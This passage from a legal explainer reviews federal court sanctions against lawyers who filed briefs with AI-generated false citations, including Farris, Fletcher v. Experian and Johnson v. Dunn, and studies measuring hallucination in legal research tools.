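No known published order gives the amount of the legal fees. The City of Athens issued its statement three days after the ruling, before the deadline for filing the account, and gave no figure. Dinsmore put the total sanctions at more than $100,000. If that is right, fees and costs came to more than $70,000 on top of the $30,000 in fines. At the $229 hourly rate McDonough had approved in the suit over the cancelled show, $70,000 would pay for about 306 hours, or roughly 100 hours for each appeal. That is plausible for three appeals and a response to the show cause order, especially since two of the officials had their own lawyer in one appeal. But the ruling left the amount open, so Dinsmore's figure may be an estimate.

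There is no public report that either lawyer has paid, or that they have told the court they cannot.

No public reports indicate that Irion or Egli asked the Sixth Circuit to rehear the matter or the Supreme Court to review it, but routine motions and fee orders often appear only on the court's docket. The ordinary deadline for a Supreme Court petition against the March ruling was 11 June 2026, although the Court can extend it and a later fee order might have its own deadline. Irion's July petition concerns his suspension and does not list the sanctions ruling as a related case.

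The chief judge has not announced any action on the referral. In his July petition, Irion said he was still admitted to practice before the Sixth Circuit, which suggests the referral had not led to his suspension there by then.

Lawyers have written a good deal about *Whiting*, but no later decision relying on its reasoning about sanctions has attracted notice. Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026) reports that another court that summer sanctioned a lawyer for fake citations, which it suspected AI had produced, and referred the lawyer for possible discipline. The similarity does not show that the court was following *Whiting*, since courts had combined sanctions with disciplinary referrals before.

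## United States v. Farris: errors from a legal research product

Another panel of the Sixth Circuit decided *United States v. Farris* (No. 25-5623) on 3 April 2026, three weeks after *Whiting*. Nobody established where the false citations in *Whiting* had come from, but the lawyer in *Farris*, Steven Howe, who practices in Williamstown, Kentucky, admitted that AI had produced the errors in his briefs. He had used CoCounsel, an AI assistant that Thomson Reuters sells within Westlaw, rather than a general chatbot. The authorities he cited were real, but the briefs attributed invented words to them and misstated two of the Sixth Circuit's own decisions.

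Howe's client, John Farris, had pleaded guilty to two counts of distributing at least 50 grams of methamphetamine and one of possessing it with intent to distribute, according to Law360's *6th Circ. Axes Atty For 'Inexcusable' AI 'Transgressions'* (2026). The trial judge found that Farris had played a leading role in the dealing. That finding raised his offense level by two under the federal Sentencing Guidelines, a points system judges use to calculate a recommended prison term. A two-level increase usually lengthens the recommended term by roughly a quarter. Farris appealed the increase. Because he could not afford a lawyer, the trial court had appointed Howe at public expense under the Criminal Justice Act, and the Sixth Circuit let Howe continue on appeal.

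### The errors and how the judges found them

In *United States v. Farris* (2026), an unsigned opinion, Sixth Circuit Judges Eric Clay, Julia Gibbons and Whitney Hermandorfer explained that Howe's main brief had arrived with the file name "CoCounsel Skill Results". Law360 reported that the document's metadata also listed "CoCounsel" as the author. The judges then read the brief closely and found three quotations that do not appear in the sources Howe cited.

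| Authority | Claim in the brief | What the judges found |
|---|---|---|
| Official commentary to the Guidelines | Quotation saying that presence or knowledge alone does not make someone a participant | The quotation is not there |
| *United States v. Washington* (2013) | The court reversed an increase because "simply facilitating the offense" was not enough | The court upheld the increase, and the quotation is not there |
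| *United States v. Anthony* (2002) | The court threw out an increase because nothing showed that the defendant had directed anyone | The court ruled on how to count participants, the defendant had conceded his role as a director and supervisor, and the quotation is not there |

The reply brief repeated the quotations from *Washington* and *Anthony*. Howe relied on these two cases to argue that the Sixth Circuit had reversed increases "on similar facts", so the errors affected his central argument. *Anthony* could not help Farris even when described correctly, because it concerned a larger increase for leaders of schemes that have at least five participants or are otherwise extensive. The smaller increase that Farris received does not depend on the number of participants.

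The judges also searched for the quoted language elsewhere and found no relevant passage that was the same or substantially similar. They concluded that Howe did not appear to have mixed up citations or miscopied a passage.

### Howe's answer

On 23 February 2026 the clerk, at the judges' direction, issued a show cause order that included most of the demands in the *Whiting* order and also required Howe to discuss any discrepancies between the real authorities and his briefs. Howe replied on 9 March, four days before the *Whiting* ruling, so the fines on Irion and Egli cannot have prompted his candor.

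He conceded that AI had produced all three quotations, that his briefs misrepresented both decisions, and that he had not adequately checked CoCounsel's work. He said that he did not know the program well, that his office had acquired it only in August 2025, and that he had never before used it this way for an appeal brief. He added that no court or bar association had disciplined him in about 40 years of practice.

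The Sixth Circuit judges gave Howe credit for his admission and clean record. They did not accept unfamiliarity as an excuse, because lawyers should know how a technology can produce errors before they use it, even when it comes from a trusted legal publisher. The fact that the cases existed did not help him either, since he had still given the court false quotations and misleading arguments.

The judges also criticized Howe for relying on staff, "rather than himself or another attorney", to supervise the AI's work. *Whiting* left unclear whether the lawyer who signs a brief must personally read every citation. The wording in *Farris* suggests that another lawyer may do the supervising, but the judges did not have to decide that question and did not release the signing lawyer from responsibility.

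### Replacement of the lawyer instead of a fine

The judges removed Howe from the case and told the clerk to appoint a new lawyer, lock Howe's briefs and set a schedule for new ones. They denied him payment for his time on the appeal. They also sent the opinion to the chief judge for possible discipline, as the *Whiting* panel had done, and sent copies to the federal trial court in eastern Kentucky and the state bar's disciplinary clerk.

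The judges did not explain why they imposed no fine, but circuit law suggests a reason. A fine under the court's inherent authority requires bad faith, and Howe's conduct looked more like carelessness followed by a prompt confession. To use Rule 38, the judges would have had to find the appeal frivolous, and any payment would have gone to the government. That finding might also have hurt Farris, whose challenge to his sentence they had not yet considered.

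The court's measures fit the harms it described. Howe's errors had wasted the court's time, delayed a criminal appeal and misused a publicly funded program for defendants who cannot pay. Refusing to pay Howe kept public money from going to the defective work, and new briefs gave Farris a proper hearing. Howe still lost money, though the opinion does not give the amount.

Farris appealed in July 2025, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1572* (2026) dates Howe's main brief to 21 October. Nearly nine months after the appeal began, Farris was waiting for a new lawyer to start the briefing again. If he wins, a shorter sentence will come later than it might have, and the delay could keep him in prison longer, depending on the length of his sentence.

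But the judges spared Farris a worse outcome by postponing a decision on the merits, which let his new lawyer look for real authority. They could have dismissed the appeal or decided it on briefs whose main cases did not support him. No outcome of the renewed appeal or the disciplinary referral has attracted public notice.

### How a legal research product works

A chatbot without a search tool answers only from what it learned in training. Legal research products also run a search, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) compares answering from training alone to a closed-book exam and RAG to an open-book one.

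A lawyer types a question, and the product searches a collection of cases, statutes and other legal material. Some systems rank documents by the words they share with the question. Others convert the question and the documents into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which place texts with similar meanings close together. The product then gives a few documents or passages to a language model with the question. The model writes an answer from them, usually with links to the sources. Many products filter the documents first or check the answer afterwards.

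Such a system can look up the year of a famous case instead of relying on what the model learned in training. General chatbots can now search the web too, so the difference is smaller than it was. But a product like Westlaw still draws on a large, edited database that records which later decisions have overruled or questioned a case.

The search can introduce errors by returning a passage that closely resembles the question but comes from the wrong state, predates a change in the law or applies only in special circumstances. The model can also introduce errors when it writes, even if the search found the right case. A judicial opinion describes the facts, the parties' arguments, the ruling under appeal and earlier cases before it reaches a conclusion, so a model that takes a sentence from the wrong part may present a rejected position as the court's holding.

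Magesh and colleagues showed both kinds of error in a single exchange. They asked Lexis+ AI, a LexisNexis product, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The search returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real 2010 decision of a federal trial court in Virginia, perhaps because of the shared name "Luther". That decision could not answer the question, but the model presented Wilgarten as its author.

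The answer also described the case as an appeal from "Judge Ellis's decision", which did not fit the claim that Wilgarten had written the opinion. Judge Leonie Brinkema actually wrote it, and the dispute involved an earlier decision by Ellis. The opinion was not notable either, since it was unpublished and only one decision outside the same litigation had ever cited it. A lawyer who clicked the link would have found a real case, and would have had to read it to discover that nearly everything the answer said about it was wrong.

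Other answers stated the opposite of what a court had decided. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research cited *Robers v. United States* (2014) for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the money it lost. The Supreme Court had rejected that rule in *Robers*. Lexis+ AI described a California rule about searching cars as current law and cited *People v. Lopez*, which had overturned it.

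Like the answer about *Robers*, Howe's account of *Washington* reverses the outcome of a real case. How CoCounsel made this error is less clear. Howe's staff had uploaded trial court documents to create the draft, but it is unclear from the opinion whether the program also retrieved the text of *Washington*. If it did, the model misread or ignored the text. If it did not, the model may have supplied the case from its training, as a chatbot without a search tool would. The program's records could settle this, but nobody has published them.

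### Deciding what counts as a hallucination

LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh and colleagues pointed out that this was true only in the narrow sense that the links led to real documents. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. The citations to *Washington* and *Anthony* were hallucinations under this broader definition but not under the narrow one, because both cases are real.

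The broader definition is more useful to a court because a judge relies on what a case decided, not merely on its existence. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) goes further and proposes testing whether the cited authority supports each important legal claim for the relevant jurisdiction, date and stage of the case. This is harder to measure because people may disagree about how far a decision extends.

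One lawyer interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of public defenders, said that the AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis often cited cases that did not stand for the stated principle. For example, if asked about temporary insanity in Missouri, a tool might give a reasonable-sounding answer but cite a case that did not support it. Because this is one lawyer's experience, it does not establish how often the tools make such errors.

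### Tests of commercial products

Magesh and colleagues carried out the best-known test in spring 2024. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly beforehand, so that they could not later choose the ones that made the products look worst. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned differences between jurisdictions or recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers graded the answers by hand, and another grader who had not seen their grades agreed with them on 85% of a sample of 48.

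Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and gave false or misleading information in just over one in six answers. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate about 42% of the time and hallucinated in a third of its answers. Its answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which left more room for mistakes. Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters product, also hallucinated in just over one in six answers. More than 60% of its answers were incomplete, partly because it searched only articles by the company's own lawyers. GPT-4, which answered without a database, hallucinated more often than any of the three.

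These figures are dated. As LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) noted, the study did not cover CoCounsel or Protégé, the newer LexisNexis assistant. The Sixth Circuit cited the study in *Farris* to warn that even tools from trusted companies make mistakes. The study supports that warning, but it cannot show how often the product Howe used errs. Its questions were also not a random sample of what lawyers ask, so even in 2024 the rates did not mean that one in six answers in daily practice was false.

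Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, published a newer comparison in October 2025. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the company gave 210 research questions to three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), to ChatGPT and to lawyers working without AI. Graders from law firms and universities did not know who or what had written each answer. Counsel Stack scored 81% for accuracy, Alexi and ChatGPT 80%, Midpage 79% and the lawyers 71%. The lawyers took about 23 minutes per question, while the AI products took seconds or minutes.

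The legal products averaged 76% on the quality of their sources, compared with 70% for ChatGPT. All the systems did worse on questions that covered several states, scoring an average of 11 points lower. Lawyers still outscored the systems in about a third of the question categories, particularly those that required them to distinguish similar precedents or reconcile conflicting ones. Howe's brief needed this kind of work because he had to show that earlier cases resembled Farris's.

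At 80% accuracy, fewer than 20% of the answers may have been hallucinations, because some products failed to respond or could not find the right documents. The test did not cover drafting court filings, which Howe had used CoCounsel to do.

A more serious limitation is that the largest companies are missing. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and vLex agreed to take part but then withdrew, saying that the test did not suit products for large organizations. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. If companies can withhold scores after seeing them, the published scores probably overstate how well the industry's products perform. An earlier Vals AI report, from February 2025, did include CoCounsel, but tested it on tasks such as summarizing documents and extracting information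 from them.

### Tests under laboratory conditions

Researchers who build their own systems can examine the search and the writing separately. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) combined two search methods with four language models to make eight systems. They tested these on 317 questions, 149 about the European Union's data protection law and 168 about Luxembourg's civil law. They counted an answer as a hallucination if at least one of its claims contradicted the reference material or lacked support in it.

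The best result was 8.3%, for GPT-5 with a keyword search on the civil law questions. The worst was 48.3%, for a small open model, Llama 3 8B, with an embedding search on the data protection questions. Switching GPT-5 to the embedding search raised its rate on the civil law questions from 8.3% to 22%, but GPT-4 did better with the embedding search.

Most of the faulty answers contained only one bad claim, including 11 of the 14 from the best system on the civil law questions. Such errors are hard to spot because the rest of the answer is right.

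The exact percentages may be unreliable. Das and colleagues also reported a stricter rate that was supposed to count only contradicted claims. It should never exceed the broader rate, but it did in five of the 16 results. The study also tested the models on European legislation, not American case law, and all four models are older than the best available in late 2026. It is better evidence that search alone does not prevent hallucinations than of how often a current product hallucinates.

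Measured error rates depend on what counts as a false citation. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) asked eight successive versions of ChatGPT to draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or its name did not match its reference. The rate fell from about 25% in early versions to 1.23% in a mid-2024 version, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1. Howe's citations to *Washington* and *Anthony* would not have counted as false, because the names and references were correct.

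### Software that checks citations

Thomson Reuters has responded by adding checks. In *If You Can't Verify It, You Can't Sign It* (Colbert, 2026), the head of the company's litigation product describes a ledger that confirms CoCounsel has read each source it uses, and a Verify function that puts each claim beside the relevant passages. Another tool looks for misstatements of law throughout a brief. The company launched Verify in February 2026, about four months after Howe filed his main brief.

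Colbert wrote a month after *Farris* but did not mention it. She attributed the structural risk of error to tools that draw on web content instead of authoritative legal sources. That explanation does not fit *Farris*, where the errors came from Thomson Reuters' own product. She also gave no error rates. The law firm Steptoe welcomed the linked sources in a later rebuild of CoCounsel but warned that a link does not show that the source supports the sentence citing it.

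Liu and colleagues tested how well AI can check that support. They took 1,000 excerpts from real appeal briefs filed before 2022, inserted errors into half of them and added 300 descriptions of holdings that language models had written. GPT-5, working as an agent that could search legal databases, caught 84.4% of the errors. It found 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented holdings, but only 52.8% of wrong page references.

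It also raised many false alarms. Its combined score for catching errors and giving correct warnings was 55%, which implies that only about four in ten warnings were correct. About a quarter of the citations in the test contained an error, so a larger share of warnings would probably be false in a carefully written brief. A lawyer would have to check each warning, and a clean result would not guarantee that the brief stated every holding correctly.

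Howe could have caught his worst errors without an agent. He had access to Westlaw, where a text search of *Washington* and *Anthony* would have shown that the quotations were missing, and reading the two decisions would have shown that neither supported his argument.

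## Fletcher v. Experian: the Fifth Circuit's ruling a month earlier

On 18 February 2026, 23 days before *Whiting*, the Fifth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, fined Heather Hersh $2,500. Hersh is the managing attorney of the law firm Jaffer & Associates. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod (2026) found that Hersh had used AI to draft a substantial part, if not all, of a reply brief and had not checked the result. Hersh answered the court twice, but the judges believed little of what she told them. When the Sixth Circuit asked lawyers about their errors, Howe admitted his, while Irion and Egli refused to answer.

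Bush cited *Fletcher* twice in *Whiting*, once for the point that fake opinions are an abuse of the adversary system and once for courts' inherent authority to punish the misuse of AI. Both cases were appeals of earlier sanctions.

### The identity theft suit

Robert Fletcher alleged that someone had stolen his identity and bought a car in his name in 2019. In January 2024 his lawyer, Shawn Jaffer, sued Bridgecrest, which held the car loan, and Experian, a credit bureau that had reported it. Two months later, Bridgecrest wrote to Jaffer that Fletcher had bought the car himself, according to *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), the Fifth Circuit's unsigned opinion on the appeal itself. The buyer had used Fletcher's email address, his phone number, and the same photo ID that Fletcher later sent with his credit disputes.

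Bridgecrest then served a Rule 11 motion on Jaffer, who had 21 days to withdraw the complaint. On the last day he asked to leave the case instead, because he had been unable to reach Fletcher for 18 days. Bridgecrest filed the motion with the court. At a conference four days later, the trial judge asked only whether Fletcher's side had any basis for disputing that the allegations were false. A colleague of Jaffer's said no, and the judge granted the motion. The judge later awarded $20,038.40 in fees to Bridgecrest under Rule 11 and $13,059.18 to Experian under section 1927.

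On appeal, the Fifth Circuit threw out both awards on 6 January 2026 and sent the case back. It held that a false allegation does not by itself justify Rule 11 sanctions against a lawyer, who may have believed it after a reasonable investigation. Jaffer had not had a proper chance to describe his investigation before the judge ruled. Section 1927 did not apply because filing a complaint does not multiply proceedings.

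### The reply brief

Only Hersh had signed the reply brief. On 18 December 2025 the court ordered her to show cause and listed 16 false quotations and five other misstatements. Elrod did not explain what first made the judges suspicious.

Hersh had attributed 15 of the quotations to nine real decisions and one to Bridgecrest's brief. Four were supposedly from *Fox v. Vice*, which Egli also misquoted. Several were close to the actual law. One, attributed to *In re Deepwater Horizon*, stated that due process requires notice and a chance to be heard before a court imposes sanctions. The judges threw out the Rule 11 award on that principle, so Hersh had invented a quotation for a point that real cases supported, as Irion had with *Adcock-Ladd*.

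Some of the other errors were more serious. Hersh cited *Lewis v. Brown & Root* (1983) as a reversal of section 1927 sanctions, but the court had upheld them. She also wrote that nobody had ever served a formal Rule 11 motion, although Bridgecrest had served one at least 21 days before filing it. The remaining three entries concern citations that did not support her points.

Elrod observed that hallucinations are now often false quotations or legal claims attributed to real cases, which are harder to recognize than invented cases. *Farris* and most of the *Whiting* entries fit that description, but lawyers still cite invented cases. The Fifth Circuit's clerk, Lyle Cayce (2026), listed five recent appeals with AI hallucinations in *What's New in the Clerk's Office?*, including *Fletcher*, and three of the other four involved fake cases or citations. In *Renteria v. Grieg Star*, a lawyer cited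 a nonexistent case with the Westlaw serial number 1234567, and the firm admitted the error. Egli's *Berg* citation had a similar number, 2012345, which slightly strengthens the suspicion that a language model produced it.

### Hersh's explanations

In her first response, Hersh wrote that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases" and that some paraphrased summaries had not matched the official text. She did not mention AI. The judges did not find her explanation credible and sent her further questions, which she answered on 12 January 2026.

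They accepted one answer, that she had first learned of the errors from their order. They rejected most of the rest.

| Question | Hersh's answer | The judges' assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Which public versions of the cases had misled her? | Google Scholar, CourtListener, Justia, FindLaw, Casetext and vLex | The first has no summaries, the summaries on the next three do not contain the errors, and the last two are generative AI products |
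| Had she used AI, and how had she checked the citations? | She had used it only to organize her arguments and shorten long paragraphs | Her account of AI use was not credible, and she described no steps to check the facts, so she had taken none |
| Why were facts about the case itself wrong? | No explanation of how public sources could have caused this | Two such errors remained unexplained |
| How had summaries produced the false quotations? | She had mistaken paraphrases for the courts' own words | She did not identify a single summary, and the judges could not find one |

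Hersh's explanation was possible, since a lawyer can mistake a summary for a court's own words without using AI, as Irion may have done with *Continental Vending*. But the Fifth Circuit tested it by looking up the summaries of the cases she had cited. The misstatements about the lawsuit are also strong evidence against her, because a summary of an old case could not have told her what Bridgecrest had conceded or served. Elrod added that if the summaries came from Casetext or vLex, Hersh had misled the court by describing AI output as public versions of the cases.

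This evidence supports the finding that AI wrote much of the brief better than the finding that it may have written all of it. Elrod also thought Hersh had likely used AI to write her response to the show cause order, but gave no specific reason. Still, the Fifth Circuit had an admission of some AI use and a record of its own searches, while Bush had neither an admission nor an explanation to test.

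### The fine and the value of candor

Elrod relied first on Rule 46(c), the disciplinary rule that Bush did not discuss. She cited a 2011 Federal Circuit decision to support her view that discipline under the rule may include a fine. She relied second on the court's inherent authority.

Elrod did not expressly find bad faith, although the same three judges had written in January that sanctions under inherent authority require it. Her finding that Hersh "misled, evaded, and violated her duties" comes close to that, and Rule 46(c) separately supports the fine.

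Elrod wrote that the court would probably have imposed a lesser penalty if Hersh had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. In *Jenkins v. Methodist Hospitals of Dallas* (2007), the Fifth Circuit had said that a reprimand may be enough for a lawyer who meant no harm, had not offended before and had already apologized. Elrod held that these considerations did not help Hersh.

Other appeals on Cayce's list are consistent with candor helping, but they involved fewer errors. The lawyer in *Alvarenga-Iraheta v. Bondi* apologized for one invented quotation, and Cayce recorded no fine, but the court rejected the client's petition and ordered the client to pay the other side's costs because of the hallucination. In *Barton v. Thomas*, a lawyer paid $1,000 for one nonexistent case. Cayce did not say how that lawyer had responded.

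### The abandoned rule on AI

Elrod wrote that generative AI may be new but that "the same sanctions rules apply", and that those rules are well suited to these cases. She accepted that AI can help lawyers who use it carefully, but held that lawyers can no longer plead ignorance of its risks. The Fifth Circuit had also decided in 2024 that its existing rules were enough, when it dropped a plan for a special rule on generative AI.

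The Fifth Circuit's *Notice of Proposed Amendment to 5th Cir. R. 32.3* would have required everyone filing a document to tick one of two boxes. They would have certified either that no generative AI program was used in drafting the document, or that one was used and a human reviewed all the generated text for accuracy, including citations and legal analysis, and approved it. The court could have struck a document with a false certificate and sanctioned the person who signed it.

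Elrod got some of the proposal's history wrong. She wrote that a subcommittee appointed in spring 2024 had developed it and that the court received 13 comments. But the court posted the proposal on 21 November 2023, and the collection of comments the Fifth Circuit (2024) published the following January has 17 numbered entries.

Most commenters thought the rule redundant, because lawyers were already responsible for what they signed. Brian King, a New Orleans lawyer, compared court rules on AI to pet rocks and fidget spinners. Carolyn Elefant, a Maryland lawyer, pointed out that false citations were older than chatbots. She quoted a footnote in *Cruz v. Beto*, a 1972 Supreme Court case, about a prisoner who invented decisions such as "Aesop v. Fables", which other prisoners then began citing.

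A more practical objection was that lawyers might not know which box to tick. Westlaw and Microsoft Word were adding generative AI features, and a lawyer might rely on a colleague's memo without knowing that AI had written part of it. The Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm, compared a lawyer who has ChatGPT write a whole motion with one who asks it to make a finished passage clearer. Both would have to tick the same box, so the more careful lawyer might avoid a useful tool or hide its use. David Coale, a Dallas lawyer, predicted side disputes in which opponents would use unreliable AI detectors to try to get a brief struck.

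Some commenters also raised privilege. Thomas Wright, a Houston lawyer, called disclosure of AI use a serious invasion of work product. Elefant conceded that a lawyer's choice of research tools was probably not protected, but feared that courts would next demand the prompts. The questions in *Whiting* fit her distinction between tools and prompts.

On the other side, Peter Wechsler, a Miami lawyer, supported a certificate because lawyers had already filed bogus cases. Gary Sasso, head of the law firm Carlton Fields, thought the proposal far too weak. He wrote that a firm could have ChatGPT write a brief and a first-year lawyer check the citations, without anyone looking for better arguments or contrary authority. His colleagues suggested banning generative AI, or at least making the lead lawyer do the review. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas, and the law professor Maura Grossman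 proposed a certificate that did not mention AI and covered all citations and legal analysis. That version would have avoided the problem of defining AI and would have applied to the *Whiting* briefs whether or not AI had written them.

In June 2024, the court announced that it would not adopt a special rule "at this time", according to Martinson (2024) in *5th Circ. Won't Adopt Rule On AI-Drafted Docs*. The Fifth Circuit's *Court Decision on Proposed Rule* reminded lawyers to check their filings and warned that "I used AI" would not excuse misconduct. The reminder cites Rule 6(b)(1)(B), apparently a slip for Rule 46(b)(1)(B). Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules* reports that Grossman and Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, welcomed the decision.

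*Fletcher* provides some evidence both for and against requiring a certificate. A certificate might have saved the judges work, because Hersh would probably have made a false statement whichever box she ticked. The judges instead had to search legal websites for summaries that she never identified. But a certificate might not have made her check the brief. In June 2025 she had sworn in another case that her firm had taken steps to reinforce diligence, candor and compliance with court rules, and she filed the defective brief about three months later.

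The existing rules were enough to punish Hersh, but the case doesn't show that they deter other lawyers. Elrod herself wrote that the problem was getting worse.

### Fletcher and Whiting compared

| | *Fletcher* | *Whiting* |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the court listed | 21 in one brief | 25 in five briefs, and two in the replies to the show cause order |
| Result of the appeal | Won | Lost |
| Response to the court | Two answers that the judges found misleading | Refusal to answer, and accusations against the court |
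| Past discipline | Finding of recklessness in 2025, without a fine | Public censure of Egli in 2017; five-year suspension of Irion in 2025 |
| Fine | $2,500 | $15,000 for each lawyer |
| Other penalties | None | Legal fees, double costs and referral for possible discipline |

The number of errors does not explain why Irion and Egli paid more. Hersh's brief had more than twice as many listed errors as any single brief in *Whiting*, where the highest count was eight, in Irion's opening brief on the council meetings. The courts counted slightly differently, since Bush put Egli's three false *Fox* quotations in one entry, but counting them separately would not change the ranking.

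Past discipline explains little more. Irion's record was much worse than Hersh's, but Egli, whose record consisted of a nine-year-old censure, received the same fine as Irion. Hersh had been warned more recently, in June 2025, when a magistrate judge in the Eastern District of Texas found in *Powell v. Nelnet* that she had acted recklessly and said that similar conduct would probably lead to a monetary sanction. The judge imposed none in that case, partly because the parties' settlement barred any award of fees to Nelnet. Elrod mentioned the case only in a footnote and did not say that it had increased the fine.

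The result of the appeal best explains why the two courts differed on fees and costs. Bush imposed them in *Whiting* under Rule 38, which covers frivolous appeals, but the judges in *Fletcher* could hardly call an appeal frivolous after accepting its main arguments.

The lawyers' response to the court is the most convincing explanation for the difference in fines, followed by the number of appeals. Bush gave the three appeals as a reason for the amount, but $15,000 divided by three is still twice what Hersh paid. He also counted the lawyers' defiance and disrespect against them. Hersh misled the judges, but she accepted their right to question her and eventually admitted using AI.

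The two courts may also have disagreed about how large a fine needs to be. Bush thought smaller fines, presumably including Hersh's, had failed. Elrod saw the same growing problem but did not explain why she chose $2,500.

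## Johnson v. Dunn: removal from the case instead of a fine

Bush and Elrod both fined lawyers, although both thought the problem of fake citations was continuing. Judge Anna Manasco, of the federal trial court in Birmingham, Alabama, had already decided that fines were not enough. On 23 July 2025, in *Johnson v. Dunn*, she publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the bar over five citations from ChatGPT. She explained why in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Sanctions Order* (2025), which Bush cited in *Whiting* as an example of a harsher response.

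### How the citations got into the motions

Frankie Johnson, a prisoner, sued Jefferson Dunn, the former head of Alabama's prison system, and other officials, alleging that they had failed to protect him from repeated stabbings. Butler Snow, a firm with more than 300 lawyers, represented Dunn. Alabama Public Radio (2025) reported that Alabama and other jurisdictions had hired the firm to defend their prison systems in court, and that William Lunsford led that work.

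The fake citations appeared in two routine motions about discovery, when the parties to a lawsuit exchange evidence. On 7 May 2025 Dunn's lawyers asked for permission to depose Johnson (question him under oath before trial). The federal rules require this permission when the witness is in prison. Both sides agreed that Johnson would have to testify and disagreed only about when. On 12 May Dunn's lawyers asked Manasco to compel Johnson to answer written questions and hand over documents.

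William Cranford drafted both motions and sent them to his supervisors, Lunsford and Matthew Reeves. Reeves saw that some correct statements of law had no citation or only one, so he asked ChatGPT for cases. He added four to the deposition motion and one to the motion to compel without looking any of them up. Cranford proofread Reeves's additions but did not check the cases, and then signed and filed the motions. Lunsford did not read the deposition motion. He skimmed the motion to compel on a Sunday night, looking mainly at the facts and the headings, and approved it within about fifteen minutes.

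Johnson's lawyers looked up the citations and told Manasco on 15 May that they appeared to be fabricated, possibly by generative AI. One case, *Greer v. Warden*, did not exist. The Westlaw number for *Wilson v. Jackson* belonged to a maritime injury case. The only decision anyone could find under the name *Kelley v. City of Birmingham* concerned a traffic offense in 1939. *United States v. Baker* was real, but it concerned a criminal sentence and began on page 987 of volume 529, not page 937 of volume 539. There was a real case named *Williams v. Asplundh Tree Expert Co.*, but it did not support the point.

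Manasco searched for the cases herself, could not find them, and issued a show cause order the next day. Within three days, the lawyers admitted that the citations had come from ChatGPT.

### Who was responsible

Rule 11 allows sanctions against a lawyer who signs a filing without a reasonable inquiry, but it does not apply to discovery motions, so Manasco could not use it against Cranford. She found no other rule that clearly fitted. Alabama's version of the duty of candor forbids *knowingly* making false statements, and none of the lawyers had known that the cases were fake. That left only her inherent authority, under which sanctions in her circuit require bad faith or its equivalent. She assessed each lawyer and the firm separately.

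| Lawyer or firm | Part in the motions | Manasco's finding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reeves | Added the citations from ChatGPT | Equivalent to bad faith | Reprimand, removal and referral |
| Cranford | Drafted, signed and filed both motions | Equivalent to bad faith | Reprimand, removal and referral |
| Lunsford | Allowed his name on both motions and skimmed one | Equivalent to bad faith | Reprimand, removal and referral |
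| Daniel Chism | Received drafts by email; his name was on the deposition motion | No part in preparing the motions | Released |
| Lynette Potter | Cranford put her name on the motion to compel by mistake | No part in preparing the motions | Released |
| Butler Snow | Employed all five lawyers | Reasonable precautions and response | Released |

The finding against Reeves is the easiest to defend. In June 2023 the firm had warned its lawyers that a language model's output can look well researched but be completely wrong. It required them to get written permission before using one for research and to check the results fully by traditional methods. Reeves admitted he knew of these requirements and had not followed them.

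Cranford's case is harder. He did not know that Reeves had used ChatGPT, and in their group the lawyer who added a citation was expected to have checked it. Manasco held that Cranford had a duty to check before signing, and that even a spot check would have exposed the problem. As she noted, that failure would justify a sanction under Rule 11. But the Eleventh Circuit, whose decisions bind her, held in *Purchasing Power v. Bluestem Brands* (2017) that recklessness alone is not bad faith. Without direct evidence of bad faith, the conduct must be so egregious that a lawyer "could only" have committed it in bad faith. Trusting a supervising partner's research is careless, but lawyers often do it in good faith. Under the test Bush used in *Whiting*, Manasco would also have needed to find an improper motive, and she described none for Cranford.

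Lunsford and Chism both had their names on a deposition motion that neither had read. Manasco treated them differently because Lunsford led the group, was the lawyer mainly responsible for the state's prison cases, and had allowed Cranford to use his name, while Chism was an associate who supervised nobody. There was also no evidence that Chism had let anyone use his signature.

He also made matters worse by asking, within three hours of the show cause order, to miss the hearing because he had to be in a Georgia court. The Georgia hearing was to start 23 hours after the one in Birmingham. At the Birmingham hearing, he explained that he and Reeves usually took citations from the team's earlier briefs. Manasco concluded that he neither checked his team's research nor asked anyone else to. His attempt to avoid the hearing shows that he did not take the accusation seriously, but it is weak evidence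 that he acted in bad faith when the motions were filed.

*Whiting* left open whether a lawyer can rely on a colleague to check citations. Manasco's criticism of Lunsford suggests that a supervisor can, if someone has been asked to do it. Her ruling on Cranford means that the lawyer who signs cannot simply assume that a more senior colleague has checked the citations. A Wyoming judge went further in *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025) by sanctioning lawyers who had let a colleague sign for them and had never received the motion.

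### Why the firm escaped a penalty

Butler Snow did not dispute that it could be sanctioned, and asked only that any penalty be "modest". Manasco imposed no penalty on the firm, giving it credit for its early warnings and for the investigation that followed. Butler Snow hired another large firm, Morgan Lewis, where 28 lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other fabrications.

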